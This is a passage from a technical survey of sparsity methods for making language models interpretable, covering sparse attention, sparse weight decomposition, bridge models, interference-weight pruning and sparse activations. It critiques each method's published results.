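Cannistraci-Hebb training uses another idea about the brain, that neurons that fire together wire together. Like SET and RigL, it repeatedly removes connections and grows new ones during training. But it chooses the new ones based on the pattern of existing connections, without using gradients.

Between two layers, the shortest indirect route from an input u to an output v has three links. It goes from u to another output, back to another input, and on to v. The version in Zhang, Cerretti and colleagues (2025), in *Brain network science modelling of sparse neural networks enables Transformers and LLMs*, gives each missing connection the score

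score(u, v) = Σ_z (1 + i_z) / (1 + e_z)

where z runs over the neurons in between on all such routes. Here i_z is the number of links from z to the other in-between neurons, and e_z is its number of links outside this local group. Suppose there is one route, with two in-between neurons linked to each other. If neither has outside links, each contributes 2/1 and the score is 4. If each has three outside links, each contributes 2/4 and the score is 1. The rule therefore tends to add connections within groups that are already closely linked and isolated from the rest.

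The original 2024 method always chose the highest-scoring connections, so it removed and regrew the same ones repeatedly. The newer version chooses at random, favoring connections with higher scores. It also starts with brain-like wiring, in which neurons connect mostly to nearby ones. The formula above is a faster approximation of the original scoring method, which was too slow for large, fairly dense layers.

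The table compares dense networks with the better of two sparse versions, one with constant sparsity and one that starts at 50% sparsity and gradually loses more connections.

| Network and measure | Sparsity | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, photographs, accuracy | 99% | 62.9% | 71.3% |
| Transformer, WMT translation, BLEU (higher is better) | 95% | 25.2 | 23.7 |
| LLaMA, 130 million parameters, perplexity | 95% | 19.3 | 25.1 |
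| LLaMA, 130 million parameters, perplexity | 70% | 19.3 | 19.9 |
| LLaMA, 1 billion parameters, perplexity | 70% | 14.6 | 14.5 |

The perceptron result is impressive for a network that keeps 1% of its connections, though multilayer perceptrons are a poor choice for photographs. The language models come close to dense performance only at 70% sparsity, which still leaves hundreds of inputs per neuron in a wide layer. At 95% sparsity, they perform much worse than dense models.

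Zhang and colleagues measured performance, running time and how many neurons stayed active, but not interpretability. *Cannistraci-Hebb Training on Ultra-Sparse Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to networks whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, as biological neurons do. No one seems to have published circuit searches or tests of single neurons in networks trained this way. The growth rule is a reason to expect well-separated groups, but researchers would still have to check whether each group does something a person can describe.

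## Can an existing dense model be made sparse enough to read?

Researchers have only partly succeeded so far. They can cut the links between tokens in a trained language model to less than half a percent of the usual number while making its predictions only slightly worse. They can also rewrite its weight matrices with about a third as many nonzero weights. But no one has made a dense model as sparse as OpenAI's sparsest models, and most of the circuits found this way belong to a changed model, not the original.

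Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, and they don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. That is a good reason to try making an existing dense model sparse instead. Ordinary pruning takes much less computing, but there is little sign that it makes models easier to read.

### Switching off links between tokens

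An ordinary attention head gives every earlier token at least a little attention, so information about one word can reach the end of a sentence by thousands of routes. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further train an existing model to use as few attention links between tokens as possible. They took the method from SPARTAN, which Barez and colleagues describe as a world model built around objects and trained with an L0 penalty on its attention patterns.

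Every link gets a gate that is either open or closed. For a link that carries information from token j to token i,

A_ij = 1 with probability σ(q_i · k_j), otherwise 0

output_i = Σ_j A_ij · softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d) · v_j

Here q, k and v are the head's queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and σ is the sigmoid function. A score q_i · k_j of 4 opens the gate 98% of the time, and a score of −4 opens it 2% of the time. The gates use the queries and keys the model already has, so the researchers can load the trained weights without changing them.

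The gates act after the softmax has divided up the attention. Suppose a head gives three tokens 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of its attention, and only the first gate is open. The head then outputs 0.6 times the first token's value, and the other 0.4 is lost. If all the gates are closed, it outputs nothing. An ordinary head can't output nothing, and GPT-2's heads often put their unneeded attention on the first token of the text. In the sparse version, this pattern disappears from about the fifth layer onwards.

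A closed gate stops a link from copying anything from its token, but the token still counts in the softmax. If the token's score rises, the open links get a smaller share of the attention.

The penalty is the expected number of open links, Σ σ(q_i · k_j), which changes smoothly with the queries and keys. Training minimises the total for all layers while keeping the cross-entropy loss (CE) at or below a limit τ:

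minimise Σ_l E|A_l|, subject to CE ≤ τ

In practice, the optimiser solves

max over λ > 0, min over θ of [ Σ_l E|A_l| + λ(CE − τ) ]

where θ stands for the model's weights. When the loss is above the limit, λ rises and training concentrates on prediction. When the loss is below it, λ falls and the penalty on links has more effect. The researchers therefore choose the loss they will accept and don't have to search for the right penalty. During one long run the loss suddenly jumped, and the pressure for sparsity eased automatically until the model had recovered.

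| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Tokens of context in training | 64 | 512 |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Loss limit | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one H100 processor | 7 days | 14 days |

The limits are slightly above the original losses. An increase of 0.02 means the model typically gives the right token about 2% less probability than before, and 0.04 means about 4% less.

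In a text of 64 tokens, a head has 2,080 links from tokens to themselves or earlier tokens, so GPT-2's 144 heads have about 300,000. If the percentage refers to these, roughly 660 remain, or ten per token in the whole model. Keeping only the strongest link for each token in each head would leave more, 9,216, but when Draye and colleagues did this to dense models without further training, the loss rose sharply. So the extra training must have rearranged how information moves through the model.

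The contexts are short, which could make sparse attention easier. As a first check, the researchers trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on texts of up to 8,192 tokens. With about 0.4% of its links open, the sparse model found a hidden sentence 91.9% of the time and a hidden password 92.2% of the time. The dense version scored 91.8% and 92.5%.

All of this work makes attention sparse but leaves the weights dense. A neuron in the sparse-attention GPT-2 still reads from all 768 channels, and concepts can still share neurons. Sparse attention therefore makes it easier to trace where information came from, but no easier to tell what that information means.

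### Smaller circuits for copying, names and dates

Draye and colleagues compared the dense and sparse models on five kinds of prompt. The correct answers depend on earlier text, so attention has to move information from that text to the end of the prompt.

| Task | Example or description | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Repeat a sequence of letters | Both |
| Indirect object | "Then, Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to" (John) | GPT-2 |
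| Greater-than | "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13" (64 or more) | GPT-2 |
| Long indirect object | The same task with longer, more complex prompts | OLMo |
| Docstring | Fill in an argument's name in a function's documentation | OLMo |

The researchers ranked the heads by activation patching, then counted how many were needed to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. On a copying prompt, the dense GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads, while the sparse version needed nine. On the other four tasks, the dense models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads as the sparse ones, and 5.4 to 97 times as many links.

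The figures for links are less impressive than they look. The sparse GPT-2 has about 450 times fewer links overall, so a circuit with 97 times fewer links than its dense counterpart uses a larger share of those available. The reduction in heads is much smaller, but it is better evidence that the computation has become more concentrated, because further training did not delete any heads.

The comparison is also less even because, in the first version of the paper, the researchers fixed switched-off heads at their average outputs in the dense models and at zero in the sparse ones. Zero is a natural choice for a head that often outputs nothing, but the value used can change the size of a circuit.

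Draye and colleagues also looked at features, which are finer units than heads. For both versions of GPT-2, they trained cross-layer transcoders, which learn to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers with only a few features active at a time. They then measured how attention carries influence from one feature to another. To account for 90% of a typical connection, they needed 16.1 times fewer links and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. The calculation for one prompt took minutes instead of hours because they could skip closed links, which contribute exactly zero.

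One prompt was `The opposite of "large" is "`, which should continue with "small". In the dense GPT-2, more than 40 heads share most of the influence of "large" on the answer. In the sparse version, five heads do, and all of them carry information directly from "large" to the last token. In the examined head, features for "large" and "opposite" shape the key, and features for quoted text shape the query. The diagram shows clearly how the information travels, but it doesn't break down the heads' dense value and output matrices, where "large" is turned into "small".

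The sparse model also works somewhat differently from the original. On the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, the two versions of GPT-2 shared only 40% to 50% of their most important heads. For single links, the overlap was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for heads paired at random. Draye and colleagues expected this, since they wanted a simpler model with the same performance and did not try to preserve the old circuits. A circuit found in the sparse copy is therefore only a hypothesis about why the original model gave an answer.

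### Rewriting a matrix as two sparse ones

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, work on the weights directly. Their method, SWD, replaces a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

This adds a layer of new units between the matrix's inputs and outputs. Unit i reads a few inputs through column i of A, adds them up, and writes the result to a few outputs through row i of B. For an input h,

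z_i = h · A_(:,i)

hW ≈ Σ_i z_i · B_(i,:)

A unit connected to ten inputs and ten outputs has 20 weights but contributes to 100 entries of W. Two sparse matrices, A and B, can therefore replace a dense one. Their product would be mostly nonzero, so the sparsity is visible only with the new units in place.

SWD looks for the two matrices that best preserve the layer's outputs on a sample of the model's own activations:

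minimise E‖hW − hAB‖², with L0(A) + L0(B) ≤ K

The measure of error is the same one that SparseGPT uses for pruning. An exact solution would take far too long, so Yan and colleagues borrow a solver from research on compression:

1. Hold B fixed and find the best A by least squares.
2. Keep the largest entries of A and set the others to zero.
3. Record what the cut removed, and use the record to steer the next least-squares fit towards a sparse solution. Repeat a few times.
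4. Do the same for B with A held fixed, then return to step 1.
5. After a set number of rounds (40 for GPT-2), freeze the zeros and adjust the remaining values of one matrix.

SWD needs very little text. It replaced a matrix in GPT-2 using 16,384 tokens. The replacement had half as many nonzero weights as the original, and the loss rose by 0.0009. For one matrix in the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, SWD needed 2,048 tokens. The transcoders that Yan and colleagues trained for comparison used 67 million and 134 million tokens.

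SWD can also work without any text, by making AB as close to W as possible. At 75% sparsity, this version's relative error in the weights was 0.366, compared with 0.415 when the solver used activations. The model's predictions were still better with activations, because the solver then uses its limited weights for inputs that actually occur.

### How SWD compares with training from scratch

Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2's 12 layers. The small errors added up, leaving the loss at 3.90. They then fine-tuned the remaining values on ordinary text, keeping every zero in place, which reduced the loss to 3.44. For comparison, they trained a sparse model of the same dimensions from scratch with a version of the OpenAI recipe.

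| | SWD with fine-tuning | Sparse from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights in the 48 matrices | 26.77 million | 26.77 million |
| Training tokens | 20.6 million | 2.884 billion |
| Loss | 3.44 | 3.45 |

SWD used 140 times fewer tokens, not counting the text OpenAI used to train the original GPT-2. The comparison is fair for a researcher who already has a dense model, but it doesn't show that SWD would be the better choice for someone without one.

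To find circuits, Yan and colleagues ranked the units by their estimated effect on a task, kept the top k, and mean-ablated the rest. They measured sufficiency, the share of the task score that remains when only the circuit is on, and necessity, how much the score falls when only the circuit is off. In both cases they compared the circuit with the rewritten model, not the original GPT-2.

| Task | Result |
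|---|---|
| Greater-than | The two models are broadly similar |
| Pronoun that matches a name | Broadly similar |
| Indirect object | SWD's circuits are necessary; switching off those of the model trained from scratch does almost no harm, or even helps |
| Docstring | Same as for indirect object |

SWD's apparent advantage on the last two tasks could have other explanations. In the model trained from scratch, the search could choose only MLP neurons, while SWD also has units in the attention matrices. Both tasks require copying a name from earlier in the text, which relies on attention. The model trained from scratch may also have been poor at these tasks to begin with. If its score was already close to zero, switching off a circuit could hardly lower it.

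The model was also a weak example of sparse training. Yan and colleagues switched off the activation sparsity that Gao and colleagues had found useful, and kept GPT-2's LayerNorm and its larger attention heads. They tested the model after 2.9 billion of a planned 5 billion tokens, while training was still removing weights. By then about 68% of the weights in the 48 matrices were zero, compared with 99.9% in OpenAI's sparsest models. The experiment shows that SWD can match a moderately sparse model on loss and on some circuits, but not that it can replace the much sparser models whose circuits people have managed to read.

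### Are the new units readable?

The number of connections is a serious obstacle to reading the model. The rewritten GPT-2 has 26.77 million nonzero weights and 36,864 new units, or about 726 weights per unit. By comparison, the four main components in OpenAI's string-closing circuit had 41 edges between them.

SWD's circuits are still much smaller than those of the alternatives by this measure. In one test on a single GPT-2 matrix, the circuit for the greater-than task had 12,303 edges with SWD and 184,320 with a transcoder. The transcoder's circuit had 48 dense units with 3,840 edges each, while SWD's had about 16 units with about 770 edges each. SWD therefore used about a third as many units, and each had about a fifth as many edges.

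To test whether sparsity itself was responsible, Yan and colleagues rewrote the same matrix exactly in two standard ways that use dense units. Both versions needed more edges than SWD for the same performance, although they needed about the same number of units on the indirect-object task. When the researchers replaced a whole MLP layer instead of one matrix, the results were mixed, and the transcoder did as well as SWD on several measures.

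High sufficiency is also easy to reach when only one matrix has been rewritten, because the rest of the model runs as usual. In the version of SWD that uses no text, a docstring circuit with just three units kept 96% of the task score. These units may be important, but the score would also stay high if the task hardly depended on the layer containing the rewritten matrix.

There is little evidence yet on what single units mean. Yan and colleagues chose six units from the greater-than circuit and had GPT-5.5 describe the passages that activated each one most. Four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, which fits the circuit's task, and one of those four responded to years such as 1758 and 1795. The remaining two units responded to punctuation and to species names. However, the text sample had only 2,048 tokens, and most of the published excerpts are about lobsters, so some of the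 labels could reflect the sample more than the units.

Another run of SWD might also produce different units. Many different sparse products can approximate the same matrix, and which one the solver finds depends on the text sample, the starting point and the number of weights it may keep. Yan and colleagues warn that their circuits are "not unique or complete mechanistic ground truth".

### Training a sparse partner

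Gao and colleagues tried a third approach, which leaves the dense model unchanged. They train a weight-sparse model alongside it, with a "bridge" before every attention and MLP layer that translates between the two models' activations. The bridge's encoder f_i turns dense activations into sparse ones by applying a linear map and then keeping only the largest values. The decoder g_i translates back and is linear. A bridge is therefore a kind of sparse autoencoder whose features are the channels the sparse model computes with.

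The sparse model learns to predict text as usual, with three additional loss terms. Let h_i^d and h_i^s be the dense and sparse activations before layer i.

**Translation.** The bridges should turn each model's activations into the other's:

Σ_i [ NMSE(f_i(h_i^d), h_i^s) + NMSE(g_i(h_i^s), h_i^d) ]

NMSE is the squared error divided by the size of the target.

In the dense-to-sparse direction, the dense model runs up to layer i, its activations are translated for the sparse model, and the sparse model runs the remaining layers. The loss is the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the dense model's own, summed over all i.

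**From sparse to dense.** This is the same test in the other direction. The sparse model starts, and the dense model finishes.

Translation alone would not be enough. Suppose the type of an open quotation mark accounts for only 1% of the squared size of the activations. A bridge that lost this information would have an error of 0.01, but the second model could no longer close the string correctly. The two KL terms penalise such mistakes because they depend on the final predictions.

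Ideally, any mixture of layers from the dense and sparse models would work. Two four-layer models each have eight attention and MLP layers, so there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to mix them. Gao and colleagues train only on the mixtures that switch once from one model to the other, and there are fewer than 20 of those.

They then tested whether a channel they understood in the sparse model could be used to control the dense one. They measured the channel's activation c_t at each token t, and its activation c_t′ on a contrasting prompt. They changed the dense model's activations by

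α · (c_t′ − c_t) · g

where g is the channel's row in the bridge decoder, rescaled to allow for the different sizes of the two models' activations. The strength α runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full difference).

In the first experiment, the task was to close a string with the matching quote. One channel in the sparse model distinguished single from double quotes. The researchers gave the dense model a double-quoted string and changed its activations to mimic a single-quoted one. The probability of a closing single quote rose steeply.

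The second experiment used code ending in `while True`, which should be followed by a colon, and code ending in `return True`, which should be followed by a new line. A channel in another sparse model, trained with the same dense model, was strongly negative on lines starting with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which need a colon. The researchers gave the dense model the `return True` code and moved its activations towards the value for `while True`. This made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker than for quotes, which they describe as consistent with only partly editing what the dense model represents.

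Gao and colleagues fairly call this work preliminary, since they chose both channels by hand and used four-layer models on simple tasks. Steering is also a lenient test. A dense model that closes strings correctly must represent the quote type somehow, and a simple classifier trained on its activations might find a direction that works equally well. The experiments show that the bridge finds roughly the right directions in the dense model's activations, but not that the dense model works out the quote type with the same few neurons as the sparse one.

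Bridging would still take a lot of compute, because it requires training a sparse model for every dense one. To reduce this, Gao and colleagues suggest training the sparse model only on text involving a particular concern, such as deception or refusals, but they have not yet tried it.

### Removing the weights that serve no purpose

If superposition fills a dense model with interference weights, removing them might reveal a sparse model underneath. Anthropic's researchers tried this in Transformer Circuits Thread on a tiny language model in which the token "IN" connects most strongly to "utions".

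They first expanded the model into a much larger set of weights. Two of its matrices, which together have 2.1 million weights, determine the direct effect of every token on every possible next token. Multiplying these matrices gives 16.8 million "virtual weights", one for each pair of tokens. They also replaced the MLP's neurons with a transcoder's 4,096 features. In total, the model's 2.9 million parameters became about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

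The researchers gave these weights two scores. **Effectiveness** is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that leads straight to an output token, it is

½ · w² · E[ s² · p(1 − p) ]

where s is the activation at the start of the connection and p is the probability the model gives the output token. A large weight can have little effect if its target is never plausible:

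| Target | w | s | p | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible token | 4 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 |
| Plausible token | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

In the real model, the weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN".

**Helpfulness** is how much the loss rises on average when the weight is removed. For the same kind of weight, the change at one position is

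log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if the output token is correct

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) if it is not

For the plausible token in the table, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.865 when the token is correct and lowers it by 0.135 when it isn't. If the probability stays the same, the weight is helpful if the token is correct more than 13.5% of the time. Most real weights help in some places and hurt in others, so measuring helpfulness reliably took about a billion tokens.

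They estimated effectiveness for every virtual weight and removed the least effective ones first.

| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss | Virtual weights left |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 | 182 million |
| 70% | 0.011 | 99 million |
| 85% | 0.070 | 50 million |

This worked much better than removing the smallest weights. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, but the middle range mixed helpful and harmful ones, so effectiveness can't cleanly separate the two.

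The main result is disappointing for anyone hoping to read the model, because even with 85% of the virtual weights removed, it still has 17 times as many virtual weights as the original had parameters. Removing 99% brought the count down to about the original number of parameters, but performance got much worse. A better way of scoring the weights probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, so a method that removed only useless and harmful weights would still leave tens of percent of them.

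A reader willing to ignore small effects could study fewer weights. In the sample, 2.4% of the weights provided 90% of the total helpfulness. That would be about eight million weights in the whole model, still nearly three times the original number, though each might be easier to understand. The total harm from the harmful weights was only about 8% of the help from the others, so interference seems to be a bigger problem for someone reading the weights than for the model's accuracy.

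The Anthropic researchers think the remaining density comes from how they represented the model. If many tokens that end words lead to many that begin them, listing the pairs takes thousands of weights, but a model written in terms of word endings and beginnings might need only one. Nobody yet knows how to find such a description. The model was also unusually easy to study because it had a single layer and no normalisation, yet measuring the helpfulness of every weight still took too much computation.

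### Which model does the circuit describe?

A circuit explains the model in which researchers found it, and the four approaches differ in how closely that model matches the one people use.

| Method | What becomes sparse | What a circuit describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Links between tokens | An altered copy |
| SWD, one matrix | Connections of the new units | The original with one matrix approximated |
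| SWD, all matrices, fine-tuned | Connections of the new units | An altered copy |
| Bridges | Weights of a second model | A stand-in |
| Removing interference weights | Virtual weights | The original written out in full, then an approximation as weights go |

The expanded model in Anthropic's study stays closest to the original but is the hardest to read. Before any weights are removed, it gives exactly the same predictions as the original, provided the transcoder's errors are added back in. The sparse-attention models are easier to follow because training could reorganise them, so their circuits only partly match the original model's.

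Two models with similar losses may still work differently. A better test of whether they work alike is to use a circuit from the sparse model to predict something about the original. Gao and colleagues did this informally when they found that the long lists that caused errors in their bracket-counting model also caused errors in dense models. The nine heads that copy letters in the sparse GPT-2 would be a good circuit to test next. If the original also relies on these heads, switching them off in the original should damage copying far more than switching off nine others.

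## Can sparse activations do the job of sparse weights?

Sparse activations can partly replace sparse weights. When only a few neurons fire on each input, it is easier to tell what each one responds to, and a handful of neurons can account for a single prediction. But the weights between neurons stay dense, so the whole model still has no simple wiring diagram. No one seems to have compared sparse activations with sparse weights in models of equal loss.

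### Making neurons compete

The simplest way to limit how many neurons fire is to keep the k largest activations in an MLP layer and set the rest to zero:

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

V_in holds the neurons' input weights, and V_out holds their output weights. A neuron that responds weakly to many unrelated things will rarely have one of the largest activations, so training favours neurons that respond strongly to something specific.

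A neuron outside the top k gets no gradient, so one that is never in the top k never learns. Researchers either restart such dead neurons with new random weights or use a straight-through estimator, which calculates the gradient as if no activations had been set to zero.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried a gentler form of competition at Anthropic. Their activation function, SoLU, is

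SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax gives each neuron a positive share, and the shares add up to 1, so one strongly active neuron suppresses the others. The first row of the table shows a concept with its own neuron, and the second shows a concept spread over four neurons.

| Before | After SoLU | After SoLU and LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) |
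| (1, 1, −1, −1) | (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

SoLU alone made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after SoLU restored performance. In blinded tests of the models with the added LayerNorm, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35% to 60%, though the gain was smaller in the largest models.

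The last column of the table shows why the repair is suspicious. LayerNorm rescales its input, so the spread-out concept comes back at full strength. Elhage and colleagues labelled neurons by their activations before the LayerNorm, where that concept is nearly invisible. They concluded that superposition was probably getting through in the small activations. They still considered SoLU a net gain, but warned that it may have made some features even harder to find. Barez and colleagues see this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example with sparse weights.

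Top-k closes this loophole because an exact zero stays zero when rescaled, but concepts could still be encoded in combinations of active neurons.

### A language model with eight active neurons per layer

*Sparse Transformer* tests the top-k approach on simple children's stories, using 35 models trained with different MLP widths and different numbers of neurons allowed to fire. Each model has five layers and a residual stream of 256 channels. The main model has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, and eight of them (about 0.1%) fire on any one token.

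To score a neuron, GPT-4o-mini reads the passages that activate it most and writes a description. The model then has to sort 20 new passages, using only that description, into ten where the neuron fires and ten where it doesn't. The table gives the average accuracy over 100 random neurons.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 0.500 |
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 |
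| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, eight active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Extra width alone accounts for little of the gain. The comparison at equal loss is the fairest on performance, but the sparse model needs eight times as many neurons to reach that loss. The test may also favour neurons that fire rarely, because almost any random passage is an easy negative example for a neuron that fires only on "loud noise" and "loud bang". But the researchers also inspected 20 random neurons by hand, including their weaker activations, and found a specific concept for each. One neuron responds to the moral at the end of a story, and another to verbs such as "plan" and "discuss".

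These scores compare the sparse model with the raw neurons of dense models, so they don't show that the sparse model is easier to read than a dense model with a sparse autoencoder, the setup a researcher would normally use.

Results from the testbed are a reason to distrust that alternative. Each MLP output in the sparse model is exactly a sum of eight known vectors, so the researchers could check whether an autoencoder with the right number of features finds them. The average cosine similarity between a true vector and its closest match was only 0.465. A transcoder, which works from the layer's input, reached 0.709.

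### Circuits for one sentence at a time

After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the main model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. The researchers looked for a small set of MLP neurons that could preserve this prediction with all the others set to zero, and found eleven that kept about 96% of the original probability. Some respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", others to hunger or a named character, and the later ones promote "eat". Setting the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" and "ate" less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

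They repeated the search on 15 other prompts. In 15 of the 16 cases, 50 neurons or fewer kept at least 95% of the probability, with a median of 12. The opposite test, switching off only the circuit, was less consistent:

| Predicted word | Neurons in the circuit | Probability kept by the circuit alone | Probability left without the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| eat | 11 | 96% | 20% |
| cry | 15 | 99% | 1% |
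| treasure | 12 | 95% | 61% |
| mirror | 3 | 96% | 91% |

Three neurons are sufficient for the model to predict "mirror" but barely necessary, so it must have other ways to predict the word. The circuit correctly describes one way to make the prediction but is a poor account of the prediction as a whole.

These circuits are also much narrower in scope than those of Gao and colleagues. Each one covers a single prompt, contains only MLP neurons and leaves attention running as usual. The circuits still have many weights. Each neuron in this model reads from 256 channels and writes to 256, so eleven neurons have 5,632 weights, while the string-closing circuit in OpenAI's weight-sparse model has nine edges.

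### What fewer active neurons do to loss

Across the 35 models, loss roughly follows

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the MLP width as a multiple of 256 and K is the number of neurons allowed to fire. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3%. Making the layer 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. This is a cheap exchange if it holds in larger models, but the formula comes from one small architecture, one dataset and one random seed. Width also has limits. In the widest layers, with eight neurons allowed to fire, 22.9% of the neurons were dead.

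Most work on larger models aims at speed. Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 2.4 billion parameters at 93.52% activation sparsity in *Sparsing Law*. In *Scaling Large Language Models with Fully Sparse Activations*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) sparsified every activation that enters a matrix multiplication, not just those of the MLP neurons. They built on their earlier method, *Q-Sparse*, and used top-k, a straight-through estimator and squared ReLU.

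They found that the gap in performance between sparse and dense models narrows as models grow. The gap widens nonlinearly with sparsity, so results at moderate sparsity are a poor guide to how a model with 0.1% of its neurons active would perform. It hardly depends on the number of training tokens, so training both models on more data doesn't close it, though a sparse model can still match a dense one trained on less text.

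### Forcing everything through a few features

The largest interpretability experiment of this kind matches its dense models by using sparse activations. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) puts a bottleneck before every MLP layer. The bottleneck rewrites the layer's input as a combination of a few features from a very large set, and the MLP receives only this combination. Anything the MLP acts on therefore has to pass through these features, whereas a sparse autoencoder added after training can find features that the model never uses.

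Learning and storing a separate direction for every feature would take a great deal of memory. The bottleneck instead calculates each direction from the feature's number:

direction of feature i = (1/√d) · R(M · bits(i))

Here d is the number of channels, bits(i) is i in binary, and M is a fixed table of zeros and ones that selects which bits each channel uses. R is +1 if an even number of those bits are ones and −1 if an odd number are. For example, feature 5 is 101 in binary, so a channel that uses the first and third bits gets +1, and a channel that uses the first two gets −1.

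With 1,024 channels, this rule can produce about a million directions. The table M is built so that no two directions have an absolute cosine similarity above about 0.06, which keeps interference low. The first 1,024 features don't follow the rule and are the channels themselves.

Scoring every feature on every token would be slow, so the bottleneck searches in two or three levels. It scores all the features at the first level, keeps the strongest, and then scores only the features linked to those. The directions are fixed in advance and have no meaning by themselves. Mack and colleagues hypothesize that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions will take on meanings people can understand if the model can use only a few at a time.

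They trained models with about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters and compared them with dense models of nearly the same loss. The table gives the results for two-level bottlenecks.

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, with bottlenecks | 3.158 | 2.808 |
| Loss, dense | 3.135 | 2.828 |
| Training tokens, with bottlenecks | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| Training tokens, dense | 2.1 billion | 3.0 billion |
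| Time per token, relative to dense | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| Total training time, relative to dense | About 14 times | About 8 times |

The interpretability results are mixed. On the most direct measure of readability, in which a language model described the features and tested the descriptions, two kinds of sparse autoencoder trained on the dense models scored higher (0.859 and 0.891) than the bottleneck features (0.796).

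In three tasks, including choosing a pronoun and completing a range of years, changing the model's answer took fewer edits to bottleneck features than to autoencoder features. The bottleneck features also showed almost no absorption, a fault in which a general feature fails to activate in some of the cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. These results are roughly what one would expect if the bottleneck features are part of the model's computation but have less clear-cut meanings.

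A feature's positive and negative activations usually had unrelated meanings, so Mack and colleagues counted them as two features. They did not use bottlenecks for attention. Placing bottlenecks before the attention layers gave a similar loss but features that looked worse.

### Readable neurons, tangled weights

Leo Gao's post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, distinguishes how often features are active from how many other features they connect to. Activation sparsity limits only how often they are active.

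The main model in *Sparse Transformer* shows how large the difference can be. Each of the 8,192 neurons in one MLP layer writes to the same 256 channels that each of the 8,192 neurons in the next MLP layer reads from. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, there would still be about 67 million direct connections between the two layers, nearly all of them nonzero. Only eight neurons in each layer are active on any one token, so only 64 of those connections matter for that token, but a different 64 matter on the next.

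This is why the circuit for one sentence can be small even when the diagram of the whole model is too complicated to understand. Finding everything that can activate the hunger neuron would require examining thousands of connections, many of them interference weights. Sparse activations may even create more interference weights, because concepts that are rarely active together can share channels with little harm.

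Dense models rewritten with transcoders have the same problem. Gao and colleagues note that the overall weights between transcoder features are noisy, and researchers get clean circuits only by calculating which features influenced one another on a particular prompt.

Gao mentions Jacobian sparse autoencoders as an alternative to sparse weights. They are trained to have few connections between features as well as few active features. He still prefers sparse weights for their certainty, but he considers it a drawback that they require training a new model.

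### Using both

OpenAI's weight-sparse models also use sparse activations, keeping only a quarter of them at most points in the network. Gao and colleagues held the total number of weights and the number of nonzero weights constant, and found that some activation sparsity helps these models but too much harms them.

The best setting keeps far more than eight of 8,192 neurons active, probably because sparse weights already make neurons less prone to representing several concepts. Gao and colleagues report that weight-sparse models can keep more activations without their features becoming polysemantic, so a tight limit on activations mainly removes information the model could use.

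Sparse weights also seem to produce some activation sparsity without being asked. The residual stream is rarely exactly zero, so Gao and colleagues measured its kurtosis, which is high when most values are close to the average and a few are far from it:

kurtosis = E[(x − mean)⁴] / (variance)²

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, while a channel that is 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 98. Kurtosis rose as the models' weights became sparser. A few extreme values can also raise kurtosis, so the rise is only indirect evidence that channels became more selective. There is no evidence that sparse activations make weights sparser in turn, and the top-k models, whose weights are dense, give no reason to expect it.

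### The missing comparison

Sparse activations and sparse weights have each beaten dense models of similar loss, but on different tests. The best evidence for sparse activations is that single neurons are easier to describe, while for sparse weights it is that circuits are smaller and a larger share of weights follow a rule someone can state. Gao and colleagues describe random nodes in their sparse-weight models as only somewhat interpretable, so sparse activations may well be better for labelling neurons. However, they didn't run the neuron description test used for sparse activations, and scores on that test depend on the language model and the text used.

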